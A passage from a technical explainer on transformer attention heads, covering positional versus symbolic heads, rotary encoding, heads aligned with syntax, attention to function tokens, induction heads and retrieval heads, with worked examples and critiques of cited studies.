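Heads in trained models rarely meet either definition exactly, so Urrutia and colleagues also define graded scores. They swap two stretches of text at a time and compare the attention weights before and after, because trying every shuffle is impossible when even 20 tokens can be ordered in more than two billion billion ways.

Suppose a head gives four tokens the weights 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1, and the two middle tokens swap places. The test uses only the weights at those two positions. The positional score is the cosine similarity between these weights before and after the swap. The symbolic score compares the weights after the swap with the original two in reverse order.

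| | Place 1 | Place 2 | Place 3 | Place 4 | Positional score | Symbolic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the swap | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | | |
| After, positional head | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| After, symbolic head | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| After, head halfway between | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

The 0.6 comes from comparing (0.2, 0.6) with (0.6, 0.2):

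$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.6 \times 0.2}{0.2^2 + 0.6^2} = \frac{0.24}{0.40} = 0.6$$

A purely positional head therefore gets a symbolic score well above zero. The score is higher when the two weights are closer to equal. The mismatched score would be 0.03 with weights of 0.01 and 0.6, and 1.0 with two equal weights.

Swapping the first and last tokens, which both have a weight of 0.1, would teach us nothing, since either kind of head would get 1.0 on both scores. A plain average over the two swaps would raise the symbolic head's positional score from 0.6 to 0.8. Urrutia and colleagues reduce this problem by giving more influence to swaps between places with very different weights:

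$$\text{influence of a swap} = \operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{|d_i - d_j|}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $d_i$ and $d_j$ are the average weights of the two swapped stretches, and the softmax runs over all the swaps. With $\tau = 0.1$, the informative swap would have 98 percent of the influence, and the positional score would be 0.61. A different $\tau$ would give a different score for the same head.

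Cosine similarity also ignores the overall scale of the weights, so 0.002 and 0.006 give the same scores as 0.2 and 0.6. A head can therefore put 99 percent of its attention on the start marker and still get a perfect positional or symbolic score from how it distributes the remaining 1 percent.

### Fast and slow rotations

Rotary encoding can support both behaviours. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?*, explain how. The encoding splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, and rotates the arrow by an angle proportional to its position in the text. In the standard version, the fastest pair turns by 1 radian (about 57 degrees) per token and the slowest by about a ten-thousandth of a radian. Since queries and keys turn at the same speed, only the distance between them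 affects the score. Pair $k$ contributes

$$\lVert q^{(k)} \rVert \, \lVert k^{(k)} \rVert \, \cos\big(\varphi_k - g_k (i-j)\big)$$

where $g_k$ is the speed of rotation and $\varphi_k$ is the angle from the query's arrow to the key's arrow before either one turns.

A head can attend to the previous token if training makes $\varphi_k$ equal to $g_k$ for all tokens, so that each cosine peaks at a distance of 1. The table gives the cosines for three speeds in such a head.

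| Distance | 1 radian per token | 0.5 radians per token | Sum of these two | 0.0001 radians per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.54 | 0.88 | 1.42 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.88 | 1.42 | 1.000 |
| 3 | −0.42 | 0.54 | 0.12 | 1.000 |
| 7 | 0.96 | −0.99 | −0.03 | 1.000 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.00 | 0.995 |

The fastest pair alone would give a token seven places back almost the same score as the previous token, because the two are six radians apart, which is nearly a full turn. Adding the second pair removes this false match. Longer query and key vectors then widen the gaps between scores, and Barbero and colleagues prove that a head can make this pattern arbitrarily sharp for any fixed length of text. A head without position encoding can't do this, because when a text repeats one token, all the keys are identical and every position gets the same weight.

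The slowest-rotating pair of dimensions is useless for finding the previous token, because its cosine barely changes over a thousand positions. This helps a head that has to find a token by its identity, since a match between query and key counts about equally at any distance.

In the first layer of Gemma 7B, Barbero and colleagues found one head in which each token attends to the previous token and another in which each token attends to itself. Both rely on the fastest pairs. The apostrophe head described earlier, which attends to the previous token only if it is an apostrophe, uses both fast and slow pairs. But the slow pairs of queries and keys are much longer than the fast ones when averaged over the heads in each layer, and fast pairs are noticeable mainly in the first and last layers. This suggests that Gemma selects mostly by token, but the evidence is indirect because the length of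 a pair only limits how much it can add to a score. The measurements also come from just ten Shakespeare quotations.

Over 128,000 tokens, even the slowest standard pair completes about two full turns, so a matching query and key can end up pointing in opposite directions. Barbero and colleagues therefore trained models of 2 billion parameters in which the slowest quarter of the pairs didn't rotate. Perplexity on Wikipedia text improved slightly, from 4.463 to 4.441, and on a second dataset it hardly changed. Stopping all rotation raised the Wikipedia perplexity to 4.859. The texts were at most 8,000 tokens long, so the experiment didn't test whether the change helps in longer texts, where the slow pairs rotate further.

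Urrutia and colleagues tested the link between speed and behaviour by training models with one layer, one head and one rotation speed. In one task, the last token was a number and the model had to return the symbol at that position. They prove that a symbolic head can't solve this, since shuffling the earlier tokens changes the right answer but not the head's output. In the other task, the model had to find an earlier copy of the last symbol and return the number attached to it. The models needed a fairly fast rotation for the position task and a slow one, or none, for the matching task. Errors were most common in the middle of the sequence when the rotation was too slow for the position task, and near the ends when it was too fast for the matching task. In a third task, the model had to pick the more recent of two matching symbols, which requires information about both position and symbols.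 Models could solve it with two speeds but not with one.

### Heads that look a fixed distance back

In *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched Gemma 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B for heads that attend at a fixed distance. They used 500 long documents, each cut to 6,000 tokens, and ignored the first four positions because of attention sinks. They counted a head if its average weight at one distance was at least 0.1. All three models had such heads at distances below 5. When they replaced the documents with random tokens, most of these heads kept more than half of their average weight at that distance, and many gave it more weight than before.

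Before rotation, the queries, the keys or both are almost the same for every token in these heads, with more than 90 percent of their squared length, on average, along a single direction. Nearly all the variation in the score therefore comes from the rotation rather than the tokens. But the threshold of 0.1 is lenient, because a head can qualify while putting up to 90 percent of its attention elsewhere, including on the first token.

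Previous-token heads also exist in models without rotary encoding. *GPT-2′s positional embedding matrix is a helix* shows that the learned position vectors in the smallest GPT-2 trace a spiral. Neighbouring positions have very similar vectors, so matching on the previous position's vector would be imprecise. Instead, early previous-token heads in GPT-2 give higher scores to later positions nearby, but a lower score to the current token because it matches itself. The mask hides everything after the current token, so the token just before it gets the highest remaining score. A head in the fifth layer attends more precisely to the previous token, using signals that these early heads write to the residual stream. It still finds the previous token when groups of ten neighbouring positions share a single position vector.

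Many heads have a broader preference for certain distances. To describe it, researchers split the score into two parts, as *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention* (2026) does:

$$s_{ij} = \underbrace{c(x_i, x_j)}_{\text{content}} + \underbrace{p(i,j)}_{\text{position}}$$

Applying the softmax to the position part alone gives the head's positional kernel, which shows how the head would spread its attention if every token in the text were the same. In the first layer of the smallest GPT-2, three of the twelve heads have kernels that cover about the last five tokens. Seven have kernels that fade over roughly 50 tokens, and the other two are close to uniform. In later layers the split is only approximate, because the vectors also contain position information.

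Six of the seven slowly fading heads depend only weakly on individual tokens. Together they write something close to a running average of the last 50 tokens into the residual stream. Some units in the feedforward network use this average to detect features such as religious text or British spelling. Although these heads select mostly by position, they supply information about the text's subject and style.

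### One model on a list of names and colours

Urrutia and colleagues applied the swap test to every head of Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers with 8 heads each. The model read 256 lines such as "Alice likes the color Red", followed by a question about one person's colour. The researchers chose nine evenly spaced lines, swapped them in pairs and computed the scores from the attention weights at the final token.

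Heads in early layers tended to have high positional scores, while late heads tended to be more symbolic. One likely reason is that the final token's vector contains little information about the named person in the early layers, so a head there has less to match. Positional and symbolic scores were negatively correlated across heads, as expected from the theorem for heads with focused attention.

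The profile depended on where the answer was in the list. Symbolic behaviour dominated when the question concerned the first line, and positional behaviour gradually became dominant as the relevant line moved toward the end. The model's parameters were the same throughout, so a profile measured with one question isn't a fixed description of the model.

Urrutia and colleagues also scored each rotation speed separately. Slow pairs behaved symbolically and moderately fast pairs positionally, while the fastest pairs often scored high on both measures, which implies nearly uniform attention. That seems to conflict with Gemma 7B, where the sharpest positional heads rely on the fastest pairs. The test may explain part of the difference, because it averages the weights over each line. The fastest pair completes a full turn in 6.3 tokens, about the length of a line, so its peaks and troughs would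 largely cancel. The test also detects previous-token heads poorly, because it compares weights on distant lines and never swaps the token just before the final one.

### Counting steps and matching letters

Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026) followed the two behaviours through training in *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*. They trained 12-layer models with one head per layer on two 17-token puzzles. In the number puzzle, the last token gives the number of places to step back. If the model lands on another number, it steps back again, until it reaches a letter, which is the answer. In the letter puzzle, each token is a pair of characters. The second letter of the last pair matches the first letter of an earlier pair. That pair's second letter leads to another pair in the same way, until the model reaches a pair that contains a number. Both puzzles take one to four steps.

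Each model reached its best accuracy once its heads had become pure, with one score high and the other low. The letter puzzle needed only symbolic heads. The number puzzle needed positional heads to follow the steps and symbolic heads to carry the answer through the remaining layers. Positional heads appeared one after another during training, and the model learned one-step puzzles first, then two-step, and so on. Letter puzzles of all four lengths depended on a symbolic head in the last layer, and the model learned them at almost the same time, when that head formed.

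The follow-up also explains why positional selection should fail sooner on long texts. Suppose a head uses a single speed of rotation, $\theta$. As the text grows, more and more angles have to fit around one circle, so some wrong position must end up close to the right one. For the simple heads that Urrutia and colleagues construct, the gap $\Delta$ between the highest and second-highest score in a text of $n$ tokens satisfies

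$$\Delta_{\text{number}}(n) \le \frac{2\pi^2}{n^2}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{letter}}(n) \le 1 - \cos(\omega - n\theta)$$

where $\omega$ is $2\pi$ divided by the number of letters. For the number puzzle, the limit falls from 0.068 at 17 tokens to 0.002 at 100. For the letter puzzle, with eight letters and a speed of 0.0027 radians per token from the trained model, it falls only from 0.26 to 0.13. With no rotation it doesn't fall at all. These are upper limits for heads with one speed, and real heads combine dozens, so the formulas predict a difference between the puzzles rather than an exact point of failure.

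The trained models showed that difference. Urrutia and colleagues added tokens before the part of the sequence that contained the answer, so the steps to the answer stayed the same. On the letter puzzle, accuracy remained above 90 percent up to 850 tokens, 50 times the training length. On the number puzzle, the model could handle almost no added length.

They then gave one-step versions to GPT 5.4, GPT 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 without letting the models reason first. At 32 tokens, all three scored below 50 percent on the number puzzle and above 88 percent on the letter puzzle. At 100 tokens, they scored below 10 percent on the number puzzle and above 65 percent on the letter puzzle. These results fit the theory but support it less strongly, because nobody measured these models' attention heads and counting back through a long list may be hard for them for other reasons.

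### From scores to shares

The positional scores of all heads can't be added up to give the share of attention that is positional. In the swap example, the head halfway between the two behaviours scores 0.89 on both, so the scores can't be fractions of a whole.

Positional kernels don't measure the share of attention due to position either. The softmax exponentiates each score, so the score's content and position parts become factors that multiply. Suppose a kernel gives three tokens weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, and the middle token matches the query so well that its content factor is 10 while the others have a factor of 1. The final weights are 0.04, 0.71 and 0.25. Both factors contribute to the middle token's 0.71, and there is no unique way to divide the credit between them. Counting the attention mass on nearby tokens, as a later section does for Mistral-7B, doesn't measure position's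 share, because a head can select a nearby word for its meaning.

A high positional score also doesn't show that a head matters. Li (2026), in *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, tested this in three models with rotary encoding. He removed the part of the rotary score that distinguishes a step back from a step forward, from one head at a time, which flattens a previous-token head's peak. He measured the effect on induction, in which a model continues a repeated sequence by combining a previous-token head with a head that matches tokens. In each model, the largest effect came from one of the two strongest previous-token heads. The loss rose from 0.52 to 2.24 in Pythia 410M, from 0.56 to 1.11 in Pythia 1.4B and from 0.30 to 0.91 in Llama 3 8B.

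Between 92 and 99 percent of heads changed the loss by less than 0.01. The other heads with an average weight above 0.5 on the previous token had almost no effect, perhaps because several do the same work and can replace one another. In Llama 3 8B, these ineffective heads include the strongest previous-token head, which is in the first layer, too early to take part in induction the way the critical head does.

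## Heads that follow grammar, and attention to function words

A head that always attends to the previous token will often attend to a grammatically related word, because English tends to put related words next to each other. In "the storm sank the ferry", such a head attends from "ferry" to its article and from "sank" to its subject. Researchers can conclude that a head follows grammar only if it still attends to the related word when the distance between the two words changes.

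### Comparing attention with a parse

The usual test compares attention with a dependency parse, in which every word except the main verb depends on one other word, its parent. In the example, "ferry" depends on "sank" as its direct object, and each "the" depends on the noun after it. In *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019), Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues tested all 144 heads of the smaller BERT model on newspaper sentences with known parses. For each word, they took the other word with the largest attention weight as the head's guess at the parent. They also tested the opposite direction, from parent to dependent.

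Their baseline always guesses the word at a fixed distance, using the best distance for each relation. For direct objects, the best guess is two words back. That works for "the storm sank the ferry" but fails on small variations:

| Sentence | Object | Its verb | Word two places back |
|---|---|---|---|
| The storm sank the ferry | ferry | sank | sank |
| The storm sank the old ferry | ferry | sank | the |
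| The storm sank it | it | sank | storm |

A head that follows the grammar would choose "sank" all three times. The fixed guess found the verb for 40.0 percent of direct objects in the newspaper text, while BERT's best head found it for 86.8 percent. The advantage was much smaller for some other relations.

| Relation | Example | Best head | Best fixed distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object and verb | ferry, sank | 86.8% | 40.0% |
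| Article and noun | the, ferry | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Preposition and its object | near, harbour | 76.3% | 34.6% |
| Subject and verb | storm, sank | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| Noun and noun it modifies | passenger, ferry | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| All relations together | | 34.5% | 26.3% |

The test measures only which word gets the most attention and ignores BERT's special tokens, including the separator, which marks the end of each passage. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention went to separators, compared with about a sixty-fourth if it had been spread evenly. In the head that links objects to verbs, words other than nouns mostly attended to the separator. This head can therefore find the right verb for most objects even though much of its attention is idle.

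Clark and colleagues doubted that the separators might instead store a summary of the passage, because heads at a separator gave more than 90 percent of their attention to the separators, leaving little for the passage itself. From layer 5 onward, small changes in attention to separators also had very little effect on BERT's prediction error.

### Grammar or the previous word?

Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, measured attention mass in the smallest GPT-2. Their dependency alignment is the share of a head's attention that connects grammatically related tokens:

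$$\text{alignment} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \alpha_{ij}\, \text{dep}(i,j)}{\sum_{i,j} \alpha_{ij}}$$

Here $\text{dep}(i,j)$ is 1 if one token is the parent of the other and 0 otherwise. The sums run over 10,000 Wikipedia sentences and exclude the first token of each sentence, which took 57 percent of the attention on average, so the alignment describes only the remaining attention.

Alignment was highest in the middle layers. The five heads that attended most to articles and similar words were all in the first four layers, and the five that attended most to proper nouns were all in the last three. One head gave nouns 43 percent of its attention, about twice the average of 21 percent.

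The head with the highest alignment, at 0.42, was a previous-token head. Vig and Belinkov also measured how much each head's attention varied between sentences, on a scale from 0 to 1, to check whether heads respond to the text. The previous-token head scored 0.004, the lowest in the model. Neighbouring tokens in their texts had a 42 percent chance of being grammatically related, so attending to the previous token regardless of the text would produce the same alignment.

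Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, ran into the same difficulty. They sorted attention patterns by shape into five types:

- vertical stripes, where most words attend to a special token
- diagonals, where words attend to their neighbours
- stripes and diagonals together
- blocks, where words attend within one of two sentences
- heterogeneous patterns, which include everything else

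Kovaleva and colleagues labelled about 400 patterns by hand and trained an image classifier on them to label the rest. The heterogeneous type made up between 32 and 61 percent of patterns, depending on the task. They treat this as an upper limit on the share of heads that could capture structure beyond neighbours and separators. But when they searched for heads that link verbs to subjects, or nouns to pronouns, the candidates had diagonal patterns. These words are so close together in English that they couldn't tell whether the heads were following grammar or just attending to nearby words. They suggest studying languages with freer word order, where grammatically linked words are adjacent less often.

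A head that is more accurate than any fixed-distance rule may still be following a simpler rule than grammar. A head that attends to the nearest earlier verb would be right in all three ferry sentences. It would fail on "the storm sank, as forecasters feared, the ferry", where the nearest verb is "feared", but such sentences are rare. Clark and colleagues used a stronger baseline for coreference, the task of linking a phrase such as "the vessel" to an earlier mention of the same thing. BERT's best head chose a correct earlier mention 65 percent of the time. Choosing the nearest mention with the same main word was right 52 percent of the time, but a system of four hand-written rules reached 69 percent. A comparable set of rules for direct objects might close much of the gap between the best fixed-distance rule, at 40.0 percent, and the best head, at 86.8 percent.

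### The best head among hundreds

These tables report the best of many heads, which tends to inflate the scores. If 144 heads independently guessed right half the time, the best one would score about 63 percent on 100 examples by luck alone, but only about 51 percent on 10,000. Luck therefore matters mainly for rare relations.

Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, repeated the test on a larger BERT with 384 heads and, as a control, on a copy with random weights. For direct objects, the best head scored 86.4 percent in the trained model and 12.9 percent in the random copy, while the best fixed distance scored 40.5 percent. Neither luck nor a fixed distance explains the trained model's score. For adjectives and their nouns, however, the trained model scored 84.0 percent, only slightly better than the 78.7 percent from a fixed distance.

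Choosing a different head for each relation also hides how little of a sentence's grammar any one head captures. When Htut and colleagues built a complete parse from a single head's weights, the result was rarely much better than linking each word to its neighbour, even though they told the method which word was the root of the sentence. RoBERTa, a later version of BERT that performs better on many language tasks, scored lower than BERT, with 69.3 percent on direct objects. A model can evidently get better at language while its attention matches parses less well.

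Grammatical information could still be spread over many heads. Clark and colleagues trained a small classifier to find each word's parent by combining the attention of all 144 of BERT's heads. It weighted the heads according to the identities of the word and its possible parent, and it found the correct parent for 77 percent of words. But the classifier learned these weights from known parses, and BERT may never combine its heads that way.

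### From matching a relation to computing grammar

The 2025 review *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language* describes heads that specialise in syntactic relations as "amply shown" in language and translation models. Four of the five works it cites date from 2018 and 2019, and one of them is the cautious paper by Htut and colleagues. BERT's results also don't carry over directly to today's left-to-right models, whose mask prevents words from attending to later ones. BERT's 94.3 percent for articles, for example, came from articles attending to the noun that follows.

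Left-to-right models still develop attention that matches parses. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, followed several Pythia and GPT-2 models through training. The match between the best heads and the parses rose suddenly, after about 2 billion tokens in the Pythia models. Soon afterwards, the models improved on BLiMP, which tests whether they give a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a similar ungrammatical one. This order suggests that the heads help with grammar, but something else in training could have produced both changes. Aoyama and Wilcox also removed heads one at a time, but they measured the effect on how well the models' predictions matched human reading times, not on grammaticality. Removing heads that matched parses better had no consistent effect across models.

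*Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) gives more direct evidence by amplifying the output of three heads in Pythia 1B and testing the model on sentences such as "I know what the storm sank", where "what" is the object of the later verb "sank". Accuracy rose, or stayed the same where it was already near the maximum. The analysis had used only sentences with a missing object, but amplifying these heads also helped with missing subjects and longer distances. It improved subject-verb agreement too, but only in sentences with a distracting phrase between the subject and verb, such as "the ferries near the harbour are". These heads therefore affect grammatical choices involving more than one relation.

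Grammar also depends on feedforward networks. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) found that agreement depends mostly on units in the feedforward networks, while several long-distance relations depend on units in attention. *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information* (2026) removed components one at a time and attributed 65 percent of the effect on syntactic transformations to feedforward networks and 35 percent to attention. Several heads contributed to each transformation, and none was indispensable. The 35 percent may understate attention's role, because feedforward networks rely on heads for information about other words. A feedforward network can help choose "are" after "harbour" only if a head has already brought it the information that "ferries" is plural.

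A matching pattern without such an intervention is weak evidence that a head computes grammar. Kovaleva and colleagues searched BERT for heads that link a word to the participants in the event or state it describes, for example "agitated" to "he" in "He was becoming agitated". They used only pairs at least two tokens apart, to exclude neighbouring words. Two of the 144 heads stood out. When they forced each of these heads to spread its attention evenly, accuracy didn't fall on any of their language tasks. Other heads may have carried the same information, or the tasks may not have needed it.

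Pruning studies, in which researchers remove heads that a model can do without, have reached different conclusions about the heads that remain. Elena Voita and colleagues found that the few heads that mattered in a translation model had interpretable linguistic roles. But *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* (2020) later found that the heads that most consistently survived pruning in BERT did not favour complex linguistic patterns.

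An attention pattern that matches a grammatical relation also doesn't show what information the head copies. A head at "ferry" might copy the meaning of "sank", which helps later layers predict words about wreckage and rescue. Grammar determines where this head reads, but the information it copies is content. It would get the same score on a parse test as a head that only records that "ferry" is an object.

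### What a comma can hold

Attention to function words looks grammatical but may retrieve content. Zhang, Lin and Li (2025) propose in *Memory Retrieval and Consolidation in Large Language Models through Function Tokens* that articles, prepositions and punctuation activate the features of the preceding text that are most useful for predicting what comes next. They call this the function token hypothesis. It is about what heads collect at a function token's position, not how much attention that token later receives.

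To test it, they defined function tokens as the 122 most common tokens, which together make up 40 percent of their training text. They then ran about 5 million tokens through Gemma 2 9B and used a sparse autoencoder to break each vector into features, many of which correspond to recognisable ideas such as "Russia". They linked a token to a feature if the feature was active at that token at least once. In layer 20, the ten most common tokens were together linked to 76 percent of all features, and the full stop alone was linked to 51 percent.

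Frequency could produce much of this result. If every feature had the same 1-in-100,000 chance of being active at each position in the text, a token that occurs 200,000 times would reach 86 percent of the features, while one that occurs 100 times would reach 0.1 percent. Frequency doesn't explain why the full stop, which is equally common in every layer, reached only 23 percent of features in layer 9. A possible reason is that heads between the two layers bring more of the preceding text to its position.

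Zhang and colleagues also asked the model where Mount Fuji is while activating chosen features at the line break that ends the prompt. Activating a "speak Chinese" feature made the model answer "Japan" in Chinese instead of English, and activating a "Russia" feature made it answer "Russia". These results show that the vector at the line break controls the answer, but the model also predicts its first word from that position. A content word in the same place might have had just as much influence, so the experiment doesn't establish a special role for function tokens.

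The proposed reason for this role is that content words are hardest to predict right after function tokens. After "the storm sank the", many nouns are possible, and the model needs the whole context to choose between them. In an 8-billion-parameter model that Zhang and colleagues trained, the loss for content tokens was 4.27 after a function token and 3.08 after another content token. Training therefore favors gathering context at function tokens. Part of the gap probably arises because some content tokens are the second half of a long word, which is easy to predict from the first.

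*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) provides stronger evidence that punctuation can store content. It identifies a direction in the models' vectors that represents whether a text is positive or negative. Removing this direction everywhere eliminated 76 percent of the model's above-chance accuracy at classifying film reviews, and removing it only at commas eliminated 36 percent. For a model that started at 90 percent accuracy, with chance at 50, this would mean a drop to about 60 percent in the first case and 76 percent in the second.

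A comma has no sentiment of its own, so heads must have brought the sentiment there from earlier words, and later heads must have carried it to the end of the review, where the model gives its answer. At least some attention to commas therefore carries content information that the model needs.

It is unclear how far this extends to other function tokens and models. *LLM-Microscope* (2025) reports that deleting punctuation and common function words from prompts consistently lowered performance, but the deletions also left the models with unnatural text. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* made a closer comparison. It replaced either function tokens or an equal number of content tokens with line breaks and measured the damage to a later prediction. Replacing prepositions did more damage than replacing content tokens at 16 of the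 21 distances tested in OPT-1.3B, but at none in LLaMA-3.2-1B. Replacing punctuation did more damage at none of the distances in OPT and at one in LLaMA. These results are noisy, since repeated runs differed by up to a factor of two. The line breaks are also function tokens and may themselves store context.

The same paper found that adding commas near clause boundaries made predictions 40 to 80 tokens later less prone to deteriorate. The comparison texts had random content words inserted in random places, so some of the benefit may come from putting the extra token where it does less harm. The paper concludes that function tokens matter because of what their vectors contain, not because of the attention they receive, partly because increasing that attention brought no overall benefit. But later positions can get information from those vectors only by attending to them, and the extra attention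 may not have helped because the heads that use the information were already reading it.

In "the storm sank the ferry, but everyone survived", a head at "survived" that attends to the comma could be idling, locating the clause boundary or retrieving the fact that a ferry sank. A count by word class would record all three as attention to function words. To tell them apart, a researcher could replace the comma's vector with one from a sentence about a different event. The head's output should change with the event if it is retrieving content, but stay nearly the same if it is idling or locating the boundary.

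## Heads that fetch content from earlier text

Some heads find a particular earlier word and copy it to where the model uses it. The best understood are induction heads, which continue a sequence that has already appeared in the text. If "Ines Okafor" appeared earlier and the model has just read "Ines" again, an induction head raises the probability that "Okafor" comes next.

### Induction on a repeated name

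Suppose a news story opens with "Ines Okafor steered the ferry" and later reads "Rescuers praised Ines", with one token for each name. A head at the second "Ines" could find the first one by matching the two tokens. That wouldn't help, because the mask keeps the first "Ines" from taking in anything about "Okafor", which comes after it. The head has to find the token that follows the match. Elhage and colleagues worked out how models with two layers of attention do this:

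1. In the first layer, a previous-token head at "Okafor" reads "Ines" and adds this information to the residual stream. The vector at "Okafor" now also records which token came before it.
2. In the second layer, the induction head at the second "Ines" computes a query from the current token. Its keys depend on the recorded previous tokens, so the query matches the key at "Okafor".
3. The head puts most of its weight on "Okafor" and copies the name, which makes "Okafor" more likely as the next token.

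Let $t_j$ be the vector that the model looks up for the token at position $j$, and let primes mark the matrices of the previous-token head. The part of the induction head's score that finds the name is

$$\frac{t_i\, W^Q (W^K)^{\top} \big(t_{j-1}\, W^{V\prime} W^{O\prime}\big)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

The score compares the current token with the one before position $j$, but the head then reads from $j$ itself.

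When the text contains no earlier match, the induction head attends to the first token and does nothing. Much of its attention on ordinary prose could therefore count as idle when attention mass is added up. Elhage and colleagues also gave the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. The induction heads still found the right tokens, so they don't depend on which words usually follow one another.

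The previous-token head selects purely by position, but the induction head has nothing to match without it. This is why flattening a single previous-token head damaged induction so much in the experiments described earlier.

Induction heads are hard to classify as either positional or symbolic. If "Okafor" and "ferry" trade places in the opening sentence, the attention weight stays at the same position, now occupied by "ferry", because that position still follows "Ines". If the whole name moves, the weight moves with it. The swap test would therefore classify the head as positional if it moved single tokens and as symbolic if it moved phrases.

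### Induction heads in larger models

Larger models are harder to take apart, so *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines induction heads by what they do with repeated sequences, whatever their internal mechanism. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, score each head on a list of $N$ = 1,000 tokens that appears twice:

$$I = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=N+1}^{2N-1}\alpha_{i,\,i-N+1}$$

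This score is the average weight that a token in the second copy gives to the token that followed its first occurrence. To test whether high-scoring heads matter, they gave models 500 words in random order, repeated the word from the middle of the list, and measured the probability of the word that had followed it. In the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 7B, this probability was 0.0042 with one induction head removed and 0.0002 with 100 removed. Removing 100 random heads usually raised the probability, perhaps because some other heads suppress this kind of copying.

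When a word in a random list was repeated, Llama 3.1 8B hardly favoured the word that had followed it the first time, so removing induction heads could reduce that preference only slightly. One repeated word is weak evidence that the whole list is about to repeat. When the prompt instead showed examples of lists being copied in order, removing induction heads from Llama did more damage than removing random heads.

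In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing all induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance at predicting artificial sequences. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse than before but stayed above chance. Removing equal numbers of other heads made little difference.

Function-vector heads can matter more than induction heads when the model has to learn a task from a few examples. They carry information about the task itself, such as "give the opposite of each word". *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) finds that the two types are distinct, though a head that scores high as one type also tends to score high as the other. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), removing function-vector heads harmed learning from examples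 more than removing induction heads did, but the reverse was true for predictions late in a long text.

### Finding a needle in a long text

The claim that only a few percent of heads retrieve content comes mainly from Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*. They used the needle-in-a-haystack test, which hides a sentence in a long, unrelated text and asks a question that only this sentence answers. One hidden sentence recommended sunny weather and a sandwich in Dolores Park as the best way to enjoy San Francisco.

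While the model writes its answer, a head gets credit for a token if the token to which it gives the most weight lies in the needle and is the same as the token the model is producing. If $k$ is the set of tokens in the needle and $g_h$ is the set that head $h$ copies in this sense, then

$$\text{retrieval score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

The following invented example applies this to a five-token needle.

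| Token produced | Most attended token | Its weight | Weight on the right token | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | start marker | 0.90 | 0.05 | no |
| sandwich | sandwich | 0.60 | 0.60 | yes |
| in | start marker | 0.50 | 0.45 | no |
| Dolores | Dolores | 0.30 | 0.30 | yes |
| Park | Dolores | 0.55 | 0.35 | no |

The head scores 2 out of 5, or 0.4. It gets no credit for "in", despite a weight of 0.45 on the right token, because the start marker has slightly more. It gets credit for "Dolores" with a weight of only 0.30. This score can therefore miss retrieval when a head has a strong attention sink.

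Wu and colleagues averaged the score over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, and called a head a retrieval head if its average exceeded 0.1. Across models from the Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen1.5 families, about 3 to 6 percent of heads qualified. Between 45 and 73 percent scored exactly zero, and the rest scored between 0 and 0.1. Counting every head that copied at least once would raise the share to 27 to 55 percent.

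When Wu and colleagues masked the 50 highest-scoring retrieval heads, about 5 percent of all heads, every model's needle score fell below 50 out of 100. Masking random heads lowered the score much less. With its retrieval heads masked, a Llama 2 model still wrote fluently, but its answer, a recommendation to go to the beach, did not come from the text. Masking only the strongest heads often produced an incomplete answer, so different heads seem to supply different parts of the needle.

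Masking retrieval heads also hurt performance on questions about recent news articles and on step-by-step reasoning, where the model has to refer back to the question and its own earlier steps. When Mistral 7B answered knowledge and reasoning questions without writing out steps, masking these heads made little difference, presumably because the model relied mainly on knowledge stored in its parameters.

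### The threshold and the task

Newer models have retrieval heads too. In *From Interpretability to Performance*, Ma and Okazaki (2026) applied the same score to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and two Olmo 3 models. They used a threshold of 0.05 or 0.1, whichever gave better results in a training method they were developing. This selected 4 to 10 percent of the heads in each model, including 40 heads in Llama at 0.1 and 79 in Qwen3 at 0.05. Retrieval was less concentrated in Qwen3 and the instruction-tuned Olmo, and Ma and Okazaki suggest that when some heads in these models are masked, the others compensate.

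In Llama, masking more than 60 of the top heads reduced accuracy on a mathematics test from about 53 percent to below 10. Heavy masking can also make models repeat themselves incoherently. So a model that fails a needle test after heavy masking may have lost more than its ability to retrieve. The fluent wrong answers that Wu and colleagues reported are better evidence that retrieval specifically was lost.

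The copying score has another limitation: it looks only at the tokens of the answer. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, looked at the question instead. Their score is the attention that the question's tokens $q$ give to the relevant passages $D$:
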